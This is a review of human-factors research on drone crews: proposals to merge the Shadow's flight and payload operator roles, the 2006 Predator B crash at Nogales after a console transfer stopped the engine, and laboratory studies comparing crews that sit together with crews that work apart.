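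Adding the loads in this way assumes that switching between the jobs adds no work. But an operator who looks away from the video to change the altitude must then find the target again and work out what happened in the meantime. The predicted load for the search is 9.6 percentage points below the ceiling, which is a little under two minutes of a 20-minute search. If each switch took five seconds, 23 switches, or about one every 52 seconds, would use up that margin.

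Cummings and colleagues noted that Shadow operators constantly had to respond to new events and that a slight distraction could make someone look away from the video at a critical moment. Their gunfire display therefore keeps a timeline and lets the operator replay what they missed. Watching a replay takes time, which the workload calculation does not include.

The prediction is also sensitive to the guessed savings. If automation delivered only half of the expected reduction, the single operator would be busy 77 percent of the time in search and 72 percent in tracking, both over the ceiling. Tracking depends heavily on the target lock, because the payload operator's load there is expected to fall by 60 percent and the other five camera proposals add up to only 50 percent. Without the lock's own 50 percent saving, the single operator's load in tracking would be about 86 percent.

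Crews did not use the Shadow's existing target lock because it was unreliable, and when it lost the target, the camera swung well away and their workload suddenly rose. Laney and Cummings proposed a better version that would keep the camera pointed in the target's last known direction. Even so, a lock is most likely to fail when the target is hard to follow, which is also when a single operator has the least time to look at the flight displays.

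Finally, utilization does not measure the value of a second person's checks. Shadow operators told the MIT team that they sometimes forgot to load the codes for the aircraft's identification transponder. If a payload operator notices the omission and mentions it, the crew avoids a problem, but the remark appears in a utilization table as a few seconds of work at most. Cummings and colleagues proposed turning the display yellow until the operator sends the new codes. That would alert the operator to this mistake, but a colleague might also notice mistakes that the designers had not anticipated.

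### The case for one operator

The efficiency argument is still substantial, since a single operator has no colleague to brief. When the researchers listened to recordings of Shadow combat missions, they heard many short exchanges between the two operators and judged most of them unnecessary chatter. Merging the jobs would eliminate those exchanges, but some of them may have kept both operators informed. Laboratory experiments on crew communication address that question more directly.

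Hunn and Heuckeroth (2006), in *A Shadow Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT)*, reported that a single job specialty covered both Shadow seats, so the Army would not have needed to combine two separate professions.

Laney and Cummings expected resistance rooted in aviation tradition. They thought that supervising drones would come to resemble air traffic control more than flying, and that insisting on a dedicated pilot would hold back that change. They had a point about aircraft that hold their own course and altitude, since a flight operator who has little to do for hours is an expensive safeguard. They also warned that crews might distrust the new automation and refuse to use it, though some distrust would have been reasonable given the history of the target lock.

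### The case for keeping two

The main objection to merging the jobs is that an urgent flight problem can arise while the operator is absorbed in the camera image. Wickens and Dixon had measured this conflict five years earlier. They based a simulator on the tasks of Army drone crews and asked 18 student pilots to do both jobs. Each pilot flew to a series of known targets, looked for camouflaged bunkers on the way and watched four gauges for failures. On one mission, they steered by hand. On another, they typed in the destination and the drone flew itself there. On a third, they steered by hand but heard the instructions and alarms instead of reading them.

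With automatic flight, volunteers spotted 90 percent of the bunkers that came into view, compared with 66 percent when they steered by hand and read everything on the screen. But automatic flight did not solve the problem of divided attention. Across the three conditions, volunteers took about 10 seconds longer to deal with a failed gauge while inspecting a known target than during quiet flight. Audible alarms sped up their responses in ordinary flight, but not measurably during these inspections.

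Inspecting a target and handling a gauge failure together took at least as long as doing them separately. Adding up task times, as Laney and Cummings did, is therefore a fair first approximation, but the sum doesn't measure how long an urgent task has to wait. According to Laney and Cummings, the busiest part of a low-altitude emergency would last no more than about 90 seconds. At 89 percent utilization, that leaves about 10 seconds to spare, which a delay like the one in the experiment would use up.

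The comparison is rough, because the volunteers had only 10 to 12 minutes of practice and the gauge failures were much simpler than a failed engine. Wickens and Dixon also tested no two-person crews, so their results cannot show how much a second operator would have helped. Their finding has some support from *Crew Simulations for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Applications*, in which 16 people each ran a simulated drone from a single-operator station. The researchers linked crashes in that study to split attention, but also to training and small displays.

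Landing is another weak point in the case for merging. Hunn and Heuckeroth, at the Army Research Laboratory, built their own model of Shadow workload from questionnaires completed by 14 soldiers just back from Iraq and two civilian instructors. They rated how much seeing, hearing, thinking and hand movement each task required, rather than how long it kept the operator busy. The flight operator's score approached 80 at landing, close to their threshold of 90 for high workload, and they saw a potential overload, though they called the threshold arbitrary. The MIT model includes landing in the enroute phase, where long quiet transits bring the average down. Neither team checked its model against the performance of real crews.

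Such a model can include conflicts between tasks. Wickens, Bagnall and colleagues, in *A Cognitive Model of the Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, included them for a single pilot of the Predator, a larger military drone, and used the model to identify spikes in workload during a mission. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that accounting for waiting times cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation.

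Much later, Cummings (2020) modeled dispatchers who oversee automated road vehicles. In the model, pairs who shared all tasks coped better with unexpected events than pairs in which one person specialized in the automated vehicles. A Shadow crew could have shared some tasks in a similar way, since both operators had the same job specialty. The payload operator would keep control of the camera during a search, and whoever was free would handle radio calls and record-keeping.

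### What became of the Shadow and its crew

The Army apparently kept two operators for the Shadow. DefenceTalk described a new drone troop in an Army aviation brigade where one operator set the flight path and another controlled the camera. One of them also had to talk to helicopter pilots and ground forces. Laney and Cummings had left that work out of their calculations, along with communication between the two operators.

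The drone was used heavily with this crew, and the fleet flew more than 1.09 million hours in total, according to a U.S. Army budget document. When DOT&E (2021), the Pentagon's office for operational testing, evaluated the final version, Shadow operators found that cooperating with Apache helicopters added minimal work. The helicopter crews, who also had to fly their own aircraft, rated their workload as impossible under some conditions. This suggests that the two-person Shadow crew had capacity to spare for that task, though it does not show whether one operator would have coped.

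The Shadow's retirement ceremony took place in Arizona in March 2024 (Jennings, 2024, *Shadow UAS retires after decades of service*). The Army had spent years looking for a replacement, but it halted the competition for one in May 2025 (Defense News, 2025, *Army halts tactical UAS competition without clear plan forward*). By August it planned to choose an off-the-shelf drone instead, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that buying could begin in fiscal year 2026.

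A later experiment used a different simulated drone to compare the merged role with the payload job alone. Sarmento, Rehder and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human Performance in the Operation of a UAV*, asked 24 volunteers to search riverside villages in the Amazon for kidnappers ahead of soldiers arriving by boat. Each volunteer completed two missions under two of three arrangements: operating only the sensor while a member of the research team flew, doing both jobs with ordinary controls, or doing both with voice commands. The autopilot steered throughout, so flying meant setting waypoints, speed and altitude.

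The researchers recorded heart signals and asked volunteers to rate their own workload from 1 to 5. On the second flight, heart rate and its variability both indicated that workload was highest for one person using ordinary controls and lowest for one person using voice commands, lower even than for volunteers who operated only the sensor. On the first flight the heart measures disagreed, and the volunteers' own ratings showed no difference between the arrangements on either flight. Sarmento and colleagues considered the results inconclusive and suspected that the volunteers were still learning the controls on their first flight. They also published no comparison of how many targets the volunteers found under each arrangement, which an army would need before merging the two jobs.

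## The 2006 Predator B crash at Nogales: handing the aircraft to the payload console

Early on April 25, 2006, a Predator B drone (the manufacturer's name for the MQ-9) crashed near Nogales, Arizona, about 17 minutes after its flight operator moved control of the aircraft to the payload operator's console. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned the drone and used it to watch the Mexican border. It hit a hillside within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody. According to *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007), this was the first drone crash that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the U.S. agency that investigates transport accidents, had investigated.

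The payload operator's console also serves as a backup if the flight operator's console fails. When the Nogales crew needed that backup, they switched to it in a way that stopped the engine.

### A lever with two functions

The ground station, at an Army airfield in Sierra Vista, had two nearly identical consoles side by side. A flight operator employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew the aircraft from one, and a U.S. Border Patrol agent steered the camera from the other. Some levers changed function when a console switched between the two jobs. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes what happened to the "condition lever".

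| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console steering the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

The payload operator usually left the lever in the middle, which kept the camera's iris at its current setting. That was right for the camera, but the same position would stop the engine if control of the aircraft switched to that console.

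The crew's checklist for changing consoles required the flight operator to confirm that the stabilization system was on and the ignition was ready, and then set three levers, including the condition lever, to match their positions on the other console. It also called for pilots in both seats, ready to switch back. CBP had only one flight operator on duty at a time, so its procedures required an avionics technician to act as co-pilot and help with the checklist.

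### From a frozen screen to a dead engine

The flight started late because the flying console could not connect to the aircraft. On the manufacturer's advice, the technician swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles, and both then worked. Werfelman reported that the technician did this instead of replacing a card because CBP had bought very few spare parts. The aircraft took off at 6:51 p.m.

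At 3 a.m., the flight operator began a second two-hour shift. Soon afterward, a screen on the flying console went blank, then came back with frozen data. The autopilot was holding the aircraft's altitude, speed and heading, so the frozen screen alone did not endanger it. The flight operator used a cell phone to call an instructor in a hangar across the ramp, and told the Border Patrol agent that they needed the payload console. The agent left the ground station. The technician advised switching consoles but did not take the second seat.

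The flight operator checked the stabilization system and the ignition, which were the first two items on the checklist, but did not open the checklist or match the levers. They later told investigators that they had been in a hurry. When control passed to the payload console, its condition lever was still in the middle and the fuel valve closed. The ground station's recordings give the sequence:

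| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:32:57 | Control passes to the payload console |
| 3:32:58 | The condition lever is in the position that stops the engine |
| 3:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on the lower display |
| 3:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 3:33:48 | A speed warning appears; the nose pitches up, then down |
| 3:34:11 | The aircraft begins a left turn |
| 3:35:03 | The ground station loses all data and video |

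The flight operator saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. According to the technician, the flight operator said that the payload console had locked up too. They decided to cut the radio link so that the aircraft would start its lost-link routine, and the technician switched off the ground antenna's equipment. Each later described cutting the link as their own idea. The flight operator expected the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a stored route until they could reconnect.

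Radar and telemetry data show that the aircraft started the routine, but without engine power it could only glide. It soon dropped too low for the ground antenna to reach. Shortly after the technician cut the link, the instructor arrived and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions. By then, neither the main ground station nor a mobile backup could contact the aircraft.

The lost-link routine contained another error. The flight operator who prepared the mission had entered an initial altitude of 9,000 feet, and nobody increased it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher setting. The aircraft skips the climb if it is already above the stored altitude, so it would not have made the climb the flight operator expected even if its engine had been running.

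### Why the crew did not recognize the engine failure

The engine-out warning appeared four seconds after the transfer, and the console kept receiving data for about two more minutes. The NTSB concluded in its letter to CBP, *Safety Recommendation* (2007), that the payload console had not locked up and that the flight operator should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis. The lever had to be forward for a restart.

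The displays made that diagnosis difficult. The flying console usually showed engine readings on its upper screen, in red if they fell below normal. The payload console did not usually show them there, because a camera operator does not need them, and they were still missing after the transfer. Both consoles also listed faults on a lower screen, but the list mixed urgent warnings with minor ones.

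An alarm also sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought the aircraft had lost its satellite link. That was a reasonable guess, because the aircraft did shut down the link after the engine stopped. It was running on its battery and turned off some equipment to save power, including the transponder that identified it to air traffic controllers.

The engine failure looked much like another console lockup. The crew had just seen one console freeze, the picture on the second had disappeared, and its upper screen was probably blank. Lockups were also familiar, as a log in the ground station listed 16 since December 2005, including two before takeoff on the accident flight. The crew had a further reason to suspect the payload console because, as the NTSB noted, the processor swap could have moved the fault there.

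The aircraft's automatic ignition system worked only with the satellite link, which the aircraft had switched off because the engine had stopped. The aircraft's software could not reopen the fuel valve, and cutting the radio link removed the crew's last means of doing so.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB gave two probable causes: the flight operator did not use the checklist when changing consoles, and no instructor was in the ground station. It listed the unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and CBP's inadequate oversight as contributing factors.

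The instructor's absence mattered because the flight operator was not fully qualified. They had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no condition lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. They still had five training events to complete, including handovers on the ground and in the air. A CBP official who was still in training had verbally approved the operator on condition that an instructor was physically present.

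The U.S. Coast Guard had a similar engine shutdown in July 2004 while operating an Altair, a General Atomics aircraft much like the Predator B. The crew switched operating positions and cut off the fuel, but then restarted the engine. The NTSB cited both events as evidence that giving one lever two functions could lead to an unintended shutdown when crews did not follow procedures.

The NTSB issued 22 recommendations, 17 of them to CBP. It asked CBP to have General Atomics prevent accidental engine shutdowns and provide clear visual and audible warnings, ranked by urgency. It also asked CBP to find and correct the causes of the lockups, make sure pilots were proficient in emergency procedures, and train them on what the aircraft would do after losing its link.

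Another recommendation bears on the Army's proposal to merge the Shadow's two jobs. The NTSB thought that one pilot might manage routine flights but that an emergency could quickly overload them, so it wanted a backup pilot, or someone who provided equivalent safety, to be readily available. Simply having more people in the ground station would not have met this need. The payload operator, the technician and a sensor operator from General Atomics were there with the pilot when the screen froze, and none of those three checked the levers.

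### The search for organizational causes

In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues argued that the NTSB had focused too much on the crew's errors. They used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts the causes of an accident into unsafe acts, the conditions that made those acts likely, poor supervision, and organizational influences.

They traced the missed lever to a confusing design and attributed the flight operator's lack of practice partly to the absence of a Predator B simulator. They criticized General Atomics for seeking approval for a pilot who had not finished training, and found it unclear how responsibility was divided among the government officials who approved pilots. They considered the ignition system's dependence on the satellite link a flaw that a proper reliability analysis would have exposed before the aircraft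 flew.

This account explains more than the NTSB's probable cause does. If the flight operator had followed the checklist, the engine would have kept running, but the next person in a hurry could have made the same mistake. But Carrigan and colleagues overstated their disagreement with the NTSB, because in its letter to CBP the NTSB also criticized the lever design, the maintenance and CBP's supervision of its contractor, and recommended a systematic safety analysis of the whole operation.

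Classing the payload operator's departure as an unsafe act was also too harsh. According to the NTSB, the flight manual called for the technician to replace the payload operator during a console change. The payload operator was therefore right to give up the seat, and the mistake was leaving the other seat empty during the transfer.

Both analyses treated the missing instructor as important, and Carrigan and colleagues found it reasonable to assume that an instructor in the room would have prevented the crash or diagnosed the fault in time. The instructor spotted the problem almost at once, but had come in after the confusion and had not seen a console freeze or heard an ambiguous alarm. Someone who had been there throughout might also have suspected a second lockup.

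### Safer ways to change consoles

The most direct safeguard is software that blocks a transfer while the consoles' settings disagree. Carrigan and colleagues proposed a warning and a lockout of this kind. At Nogales, the software would have blocked the transfer because the engine's fuel valve was open and the payload console's lever was in a position that would close it. NATO's control request includes no such check, so a manufacturer has to add it.

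The comparison should use the engine setting the aircraft is following, because a frozen console may report its own lever positions incorrectly. If a mismatch blocks the transfer completely, a faulty lever sensor could leave the crew stuck with a console that no longer works. An override would solve this but would let a hurried operator repeat the mistake. Alternatively, the aircraft could keep its last engine setting until the flight operator moves the new lever to match, which would allow an immediate transfer without stopping the engine.

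The payload console should also show the flight display before it takes control. Ideally it would show the engine's current state next to the state that the console's levers would command, for example "fuel valve: open" beside "after transfer: closed". A display is less reliable than a block because the operator has to read it, and the Nogales flight operator missed an engine warning that was on the lower screen.

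Dangerous functions also need their own controls. If the camera's iris had a separate knob, the payload operator would have no reason to leave the fuel lever in the middle, and the two consoles could still be interchangeable. But someone could still leave an unused fuel lever in the wrong position. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, quotes a flight operator describing a transfer on the ground. One station had the engine at idle and the parking brake on, while the receiving station had power at 80 percent and the brake off. When control switched, the engine revved up and the aircraft jumped its chocks. That account didn't involve a camera control, so operators would still need to compare settings even with separate controls.

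The position of a dedicated control matters too. Another flight operator quoted by Hobbs accidentally shut down an engine while hurrying to lower the landing gear, because the two switches were next to each other. Concannon and Worrells, in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System*, mention a Shadow that the Army lost after someone sent the engine-stop command by mistake as the aircraft returned to land.

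These safeguards matter more for a separated crew. The instructor at Nogales found the fault by looking at the levers, but a crew in different buildings would have needed software or a careful voice check to find it.

After the crash, General Atomics proposed blocking transfers between mismatched consoles, but the NTSB could not judge the change in 2007 because CBP and the company had not released the details. Concannon and Worrells later reported that the company had changed software and hardware to prevent accidental shutdowns. In spring 2012, they surveyed crew members who worked with the company's aircraft, mostly CBP employees, and received 39 usable replies.

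Of those 39 people, 34 agreed that their aircraft had measures to prevent accidental engine shutdowns. Fewer considered the warnings adequate (28 for the visual ones and 24 for the audible ones). Only 13 agreed that the controls reflected current knowledge of human factors, while 21 disagreed. Concannon worked for General Atomics, and the survey recorded opinions rather than tests of the equipment. Even so, the replies suggest that the company had dealt with the specific fault better than with the general design of the consoles.

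### How the safeguards compare with NASA's guidelines

Alan Hobbs and Beth Lyall drafted guidelines for ground stations as part of a NASA program. Hobbs and Shively explained why the program was needed in *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*. They wrote that designers could have avoided some problems by following existing cockpit principles, but that other problems pointed to a lack of suitable guidance.

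The case for separate controls has the clearest support. Citing the 2016 edition of the guidelines, Hobbs lists controls that combine a critical function with a noncritical one among the known defects of ground stations. The condition lever at Nogales was such a control. Hobbs also cites the guidelines on ranking alarms and displays by importance and on confirming to the pilot that the aircraft has received a command. That confirmation would have helped the flight operator tell whether the console had frozen.

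The guidelines are stricter about systems that deliberately end a flight, for example by releasing a parachute. They call for two distinct and dissimilar actions to trigger such a system, with visual and audible warnings before it activates. At Nogales, the engine stopped without anyone touching the fuel lever. Stopping the only engine in flight can have a similar result to triggering one of these systems, so similar protection seems reasonable.

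NASA researchers also supported checking the settings before a transfer. In *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, Shively, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) told a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, that both stations must have consistent settings before control passes between them. They wrote that if only one of two adjacent consoles can have control, the crew needs a clear indication of which one has it. But they did not specify a method, and Hobbs still listed how pilots should confirm that the settings match as an unanswered question.

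Researchers have paid more attention to the timing of the transfer. Hobbs describes three ways to time it: control can switch instantly, both stations can be connected for a while, or the old station can disconnect before the new one connects. The Federal Aviation Administration has ruled out the third, which leaves a gap in control, for future flights in civil airspace. An overlap would let the crew switch back, but only if the old console still works. None of these methods prevents an engine shutdown unless a person or an automated check also compares the two consoles' settings.

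A more recent project at the standards body ASTM, *New Practice for UAS Ground Control System Human Factors*, aims to set minimum human-factors requirements for ground stations whose crews cannot see their automated aircraft directly. The practice would draw on existing guidance for crewed and uncrewed aviation.

### Other handovers, and what one crash cannot settle

Shively and colleagues wrote that several accidents had followed transfers between stations with different modes or settings. Console problems also continued at CBP. In November 2006, a crew brought another Predator B home after a lockup, but a camera fault changed the view during landing and the flight operator steered the aircraft off the runway. In December 2012, an MQ-9 crashed in Nevada after a misconfigured throttle commanded reverse thrust without the flight operator realizing it. No transfer in flight was involved, which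 shows that a crew can misjudge what a lever will do even when nobody changes consoles.

Crews can also catch mistakes during handovers. Hobbs quotes a crew member whose team had not updated the lost-link route during a flight. The aircraft would have flown into terrain if it had lost contact, but the incoming crew noticed the error during the handover. The 3 a.m. briefing at Nogales was a similar opportunity to notice the outdated lost-link altitude. The flight operator remembered the briefing as normal, with no changes to report.

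One crash cannot show how often console changes go wrong. That would require counting the changes crews completed safely as well as those that failed. Hobbs, Cardoza and Null (2021), in *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, noted a general shortage of incident data on remotely piloted aircraft. They instead collected pilots' accounts of critical incidents, which can reveal how errors happen but not how common they are. CBP's MQ-9s had 53 accidents per 100,000 flight hours from 2006 to 2010, but Hobbs cautioned that this rate was based on relatively few hours.

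The NTSB also had no recording of conversations in the ground station, so it could not reconstruct how the flight operator and the technician came to believe that the second console had failed. It recommended that CBP record such conversations. In the 2012 survey, 16 of the 39 crew members agreed that their organization required these recordings and 17 disagreed. The NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007) also recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration require every drone operator to report safety-related incidents and malfunctions within 30 days, to build up evidence from more than one crash.

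## Laboratory crews in the same room and apart

In a laboratory, researchers can compare how crews perform the same mission when their members sit together and when they sit apart. An accident report doesn't allow this comparison, because the mission was flown in only one arrangement. Cooke, DeJoode and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Individual and Team Cognition in Uninhabited Air Vehicle Command-and-Control*, ran two experiments in which crews of three students flew a simulated reconnaissance drone. Half of the crews worked together in one room and half worked apart.

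### A photo mission for three people

Cooke and colleagues modeled the simulator on the work of Predator crews in Nevada, but gave it simpler controls that a beginner could learn in about an hour and a half. The flight operator set the drone's speed, heading and altitude and monitored its systems. The payload operator adjusted the camera, photographed the targets and monitored the camera equipment. The third person was a navigator, who planned the route around restricted airspace and other limits. (A later experiment gave the flight operator's job in this task to a computer program.)

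No crew member could complete a mission alone. The navigator had details that the other two needed, such as altitude and speed restrictions and how close the drone had to get to a target. The flight operator and payload operator then had to agree on how to approach the target. Each student learned their own job first, from slides, tests and practice, so the early missions mainly taught them how to work with the others.

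Each mission lasted up to 40 minutes. In the first four missions, the crew had nine targets to photograph. The workload then rose to 20 targets, with more constraints on the route. Crews in the first experiment flew seven missions over two days, three of them with the higher workload. Crews in the second flew five missions in one day, only the last with the higher workload. Each experiment had 20 crews, ten in the same room and ten apart.

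In separated crews, two members sat in the same room with partitions between them and the third sat somewhere else. Crews that worked together had no partitions during missions and could look at each other's screens. Both kinds of crew talked through headsets and pressed buttons to choose who would hear them. Cooke and colleagues kept the headsets because real Predator operators use them even when they sit side by side. The experiments therefore tested what happens when crew members cannot see each other or each other's screens. They did not compare ordinary conversation with a voice link, and a laboratory intercom has none of the delay of a satellite connection.

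Each crew had a single performance score, which started at 1,000 points in each mission. Crews lost points for leaving warnings and alarms unresolved and for reaching important waypoints or photographing targets slowly. Two experimenters also watched by camera, listened to the crew and rated its teamwork. They interrupted each mission with questions that tested situation awareness, such as how many targets the crew would have photographed by the end. Separate tests measured what each member knew about the task and about who needed to give which information to whom.

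### Separated crews scored about as well

The table shows the average scores.

| Mission | First experiment, together | First experiment, apart | Second experiment, together | Second experiment, apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (9 targets) | 290 | 239 | 282 | 289 |
| 2 (9 targets) | 340 | 327 | 362 | 372 |
| 3 (9 targets) | 378 | 398 | 409 | 439 |
| 4 (9 targets) | 446 | 420 | 419 | 437 |
| 5 (20 targets) | 338 | 378 | 359 | 335 |
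| 6 (20 targets) | 355 | 360 | | |
| 7 (20 targets) | 357 | 392 | | |

Averaged over all missions, separated crews scored one point higher than crews in the same room in the first experiment and eight points higher in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both groups improved at a similar rate over the first four missions, although Cooke and colleagues had expected separated crews to learn more slowly.

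The higher workload reduced the average score between the fourth and fifth missions, from 433 to 358 in the first experiment and from 428 to 347 in the second. The extra work seems to have fallen mainly on the navigators, whose individual scores dropped while the flight operators' did not. Navigators in separated crews reported less time pressure, and less pressure from their teammates, than navigators who sat with their crews.

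The two experiments give little reason to think that separation helps crews cope with more targets. When the number of targets rose in the first experiment, crews that sat together lost 108 points and separated crews lost 42. The pattern reversed in the second, where crews that sat together lost 60 points and separated crews lost 102, although that difference was not significant.

Differences between the students complicated the first experiment. Three of the crews that sat together included both men and women, had low average scores on a test of working memory, and performed badly. When Cooke and colleagues excluded these three, the remaining crews that sat together averaged 394 on the easier missions, significantly more than the separated crews' 346. That comparison favors the crews that sat together, because the researchers removed weak crews from only that group and did so after seeing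 the scores. Still, it was a reason to check whether the mix of students had hidden a real disadvantage of separation. The researchers recruited only men for the second experiment and found no advantage for sitting together.

### How much harm the experiments could have missed

Ten crews per group is a small sample. At the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, an experiment of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, a measure of how much crews within a group vary. Cooke and colleagues used a looser threshold of 10 percent, which lowers that minimum to about 1.2.

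In the fourth mission of the second experiment, the standard deviation within each group was about 98 points, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference at the 5 percent threshold only if the true gap was at least about 130 points. The separated crews scored 18 points higher than the crews in the same room, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 74 points lower to 110 points higher.

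In the same experiment, increasing the number of targets from nine to 20 lowered crews' scores by an average of 81 points. The results for that one mission are therefore compatible with separation lowering scores by almost as much. The overall comparison is more sensitive because averaging several missions evens out some of the chance variation, but it could still have missed a moderate effect.

The workload effect was easier to detect because every crew flew at both workload levels, so Cooke and colleagues could compare each crew with itself. They could not do this for separation because each crew stayed in one arrangement throughout. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between crews working together and crews working apart would take about 64 crews of each kind, or 384 people in total. Having each crew work both ways would take far fewer crews, but they would first have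 to practice until their scores stopped rising so that practice did not favor whichever arrangement came second.

Cooke and colleagues acknowledged the low statistical power but were confident that separation had not harmed performance, partly because the separated crews did better on average. A more cautious reading is that separation did not cause a large loss in this task. A smaller but steady loss of, say, one photograph in ten is still possible, which matters to anyone deciding whether to put a payload operator in another building.

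### What separated crews discussed less and knew less about

The MIT team had considered most of the Shadow operators' chatter unnecessary. The student crews offer some evidence on whether such talk matters.

In the first experiment, crews that sat together did better than separated crews on a checklist of useful team behavior. In the fourth mission, for example, they earned 66 percent of the available points, compared with 48 percent for separated crews. They did better mainly because they discussed their performance after a mission. They also talked more about performance before a mission and more often pointed out new targets before reaching them. The two groups were similar in the exchanges essential to a mission, such as when the flight operator and payload operator coordinated over a target.

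Part of this difference may come from the experiment's design. After each mission, members of crews that sat together could see everyone's individual score, while members of separated crews saw only their own score and the crew's. A flight operator who can see that the payload operator lost points has a reason to ask what went wrong. Crews in different buildings could share individual scores just as easily.

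In the second experiment, the overall difference on the checklist was not significant, but discussion after the mission was again the behavior that best distinguished the two groups. This time the separated crews also knew less about the task. Each student rated how closely 55 pairs of terms, such as "altitude" and "zoom," were related, and Cooke and colleagues compared the ratings with those of high scorers from earlier experiments. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.50 for crews that sat together and 0.44 for separated crews. Members of separated crews knew less about both their own jobs and their teammates' jobs.

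The gap disappeared when the three members of each crew discussed the ratings over their headsets and agreed on an answer. Crews that sat together then averaged 0.61, and separated crews averaged 0.62. The separated students knew less individually but could make up for it by asking each other. A separated crew may therefore do well while everyone is available to answer questions, but struggle when the voice link fails or a colleague is too busy to reply.

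Separation had no overall effect on the accuracy of answers to the situation awareness questions in either experiment. However, Cooke and colleagues suspected that the main one, about the number of targets, partly measured how well crews could predict their own scores. They also ran dozens of tests with a 10 percent significance threshold, so some of the smaller differences in knowledge probably arose by chance.

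Knowing more about the task did not clearly raise a crew's score. In the second experiment, the experimenters' ratings of communication, decision-making and other teamwork had correlations of 0.68 and 0.59 with performance in the last two missions, while tests of task knowledge had no significant correlation with it. The correlations for teamwork may be partly due to the raters having watched the missions, because a crew that is photographing every target tends to look well coordinated. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, sharing information about the task also had no clear benefit. Ten crews could discuss the task during breaks and look at each other's displays, while eight others could do neither, and the two groups performed equally well.

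### How separated crews talked

Cooke, Gorman and colleagues (2005), in *Using Team Communication to Understand Team Cognition*, analyzed recordings of crews from both experiments. Separated crews spent less time talking but used more words per second, 1.07 compared with 0.87. The difference was highly statistically significant, though the test treated 170 mission transcripts as independent when each crew had supplied several. Cooke and colleagues interpreted the difference as a terser style that got to the point faster.

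Separated crews may have made less small talk, but the content of their conversations was otherwise hard to distinguish from that of crews in the same room. A statistical comparison of the vocabulary in whole transcripts did not reveal which crews had sat together. Measures of how efficiently crews conveyed content and how consistently they stayed on a subject gave conflicting results across the two experiments.

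In crews that sat together, the navigator tended to lead the conversation and the flight operator to respond. These roles were usually reversed in separated crews, which also used more distinct communication patterns within a mission. The crews with the best scores had generally settled into a few stable patterns, yet separated crews scored about as well as those that sat together. Cooke and colleagues suggested that the separated crews were adapting to their situation. If so, a fixed script for every exchange might suit a crew that sits together better than one that works apart.

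In the sixth mission of the first experiment, the flight operator could not hear the navigator for five minutes before the drone entered a target area. Navigators began to speak more to the payload operator, and payload operators spoke more to the flight operator, so the navigator's information reached the flight operator indirectly. Crews that sat together also began to use more communication patterns, as separated crews had done from the start. The average score was 358, the same as in the previous mission, so the interruption did not obviously lower performance.

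In a crew of two, nobody else can relay a message. If the flight operator stops hearing the payload operator, the two need another channel, such as a text window or a second radio, and need to have agreed beforehand when to use it.

In the separated crews, the flight operator and payload operator were probably the two people who shared a room, with a partition between them. In the second experiment, they talked to each other more than flight and payload operators in crews that sat together, which Cooke and colleagues attributed to the navigator being farther away. They could not see each other's screens, but they may have overheard each other, which a payload operator in another building could not do.

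Practice in working over headsets may matter as much as whether the crew shares a room. In a third, smaller experiment, Cooke and colleagues (2004) tested five teams whose members already knew each other. One was made up of three men who had played the online shooting game Counter-Strike together for two or three hours a day for more than a year, usually from different places over headsets. They were among the best teams, along with a group of the laboratory's own experimenters, who knew how the scoring worked. A team from a company that built drones did much worse in the fourth mission. All five teams sat in one room for the test, and five teams are too few to separate the effects of headset practice from those of gaming skill or friendship. Still, the result suggests that two operators who will work apart should train together over the equipment they will use.

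### Six people around a table

Canadian military researchers tested larger crews and found more reason to keep people together. Hu and colleagues' staffing review describes a simulation in which six-person crews worked in three layouts: separated by partitions, all facing the same way as in a classroom with no partitions, and seated around a shared table.

The shared table appeared to work best, according to both experts' ratings of the crews and the crew members' own reports, and situation awareness was highest there too. It also did better than the classroom layout, which had no partitions either, so the absence of partitions cannot fully explain the result. People at a table can see each other's faces and notice who is busy or confused, which is hard from behind a row of colleagues. This suggests that a copy of a colleague's screen might not give a separated crew everything the table provides.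 A camera view of the colleague, or a simple signal that they are busy, might supply some of what is missing.

In an earlier Canadian trial, two six-person crews flew a simulated mission. Each crew had a flight operator, a payload operator, an image analyst, an electronic warfare analyst (who studies radio and radar signals) and two people who wrote reports. According to Hu and colleagues, every member performed well individually, but one crew did poorly as a whole. Its members coordinated too little, so they misunderstood the situation and made bad decisions. The crews also lost track of the drone, left it badly placed for the mission and broke the rules on when they could use weapons.

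The researchers responded by proposing a display that would show everyone which steps toward permission to fire were complete and which were outstanding. A shared checklist like this could help people in different rooms as much as people in the same one, but it would address only one of the failures. The other failure, the badly placed drone, involved keeping track of the aircraft's position while attending to the imagery, and a list of permissions would not help with that.

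The Canadian trial had only two crews, so it can show that good individuals may form a poor crew but not how often this happens. Among the students, high-scoring crews tended to have members with high individual scores, partly because a payload operator in the simulator cannot photograph a target unless the flight operator gets the drone there. In the Canadian trial, someone could apparently do their own job well without giving the others what they needed.

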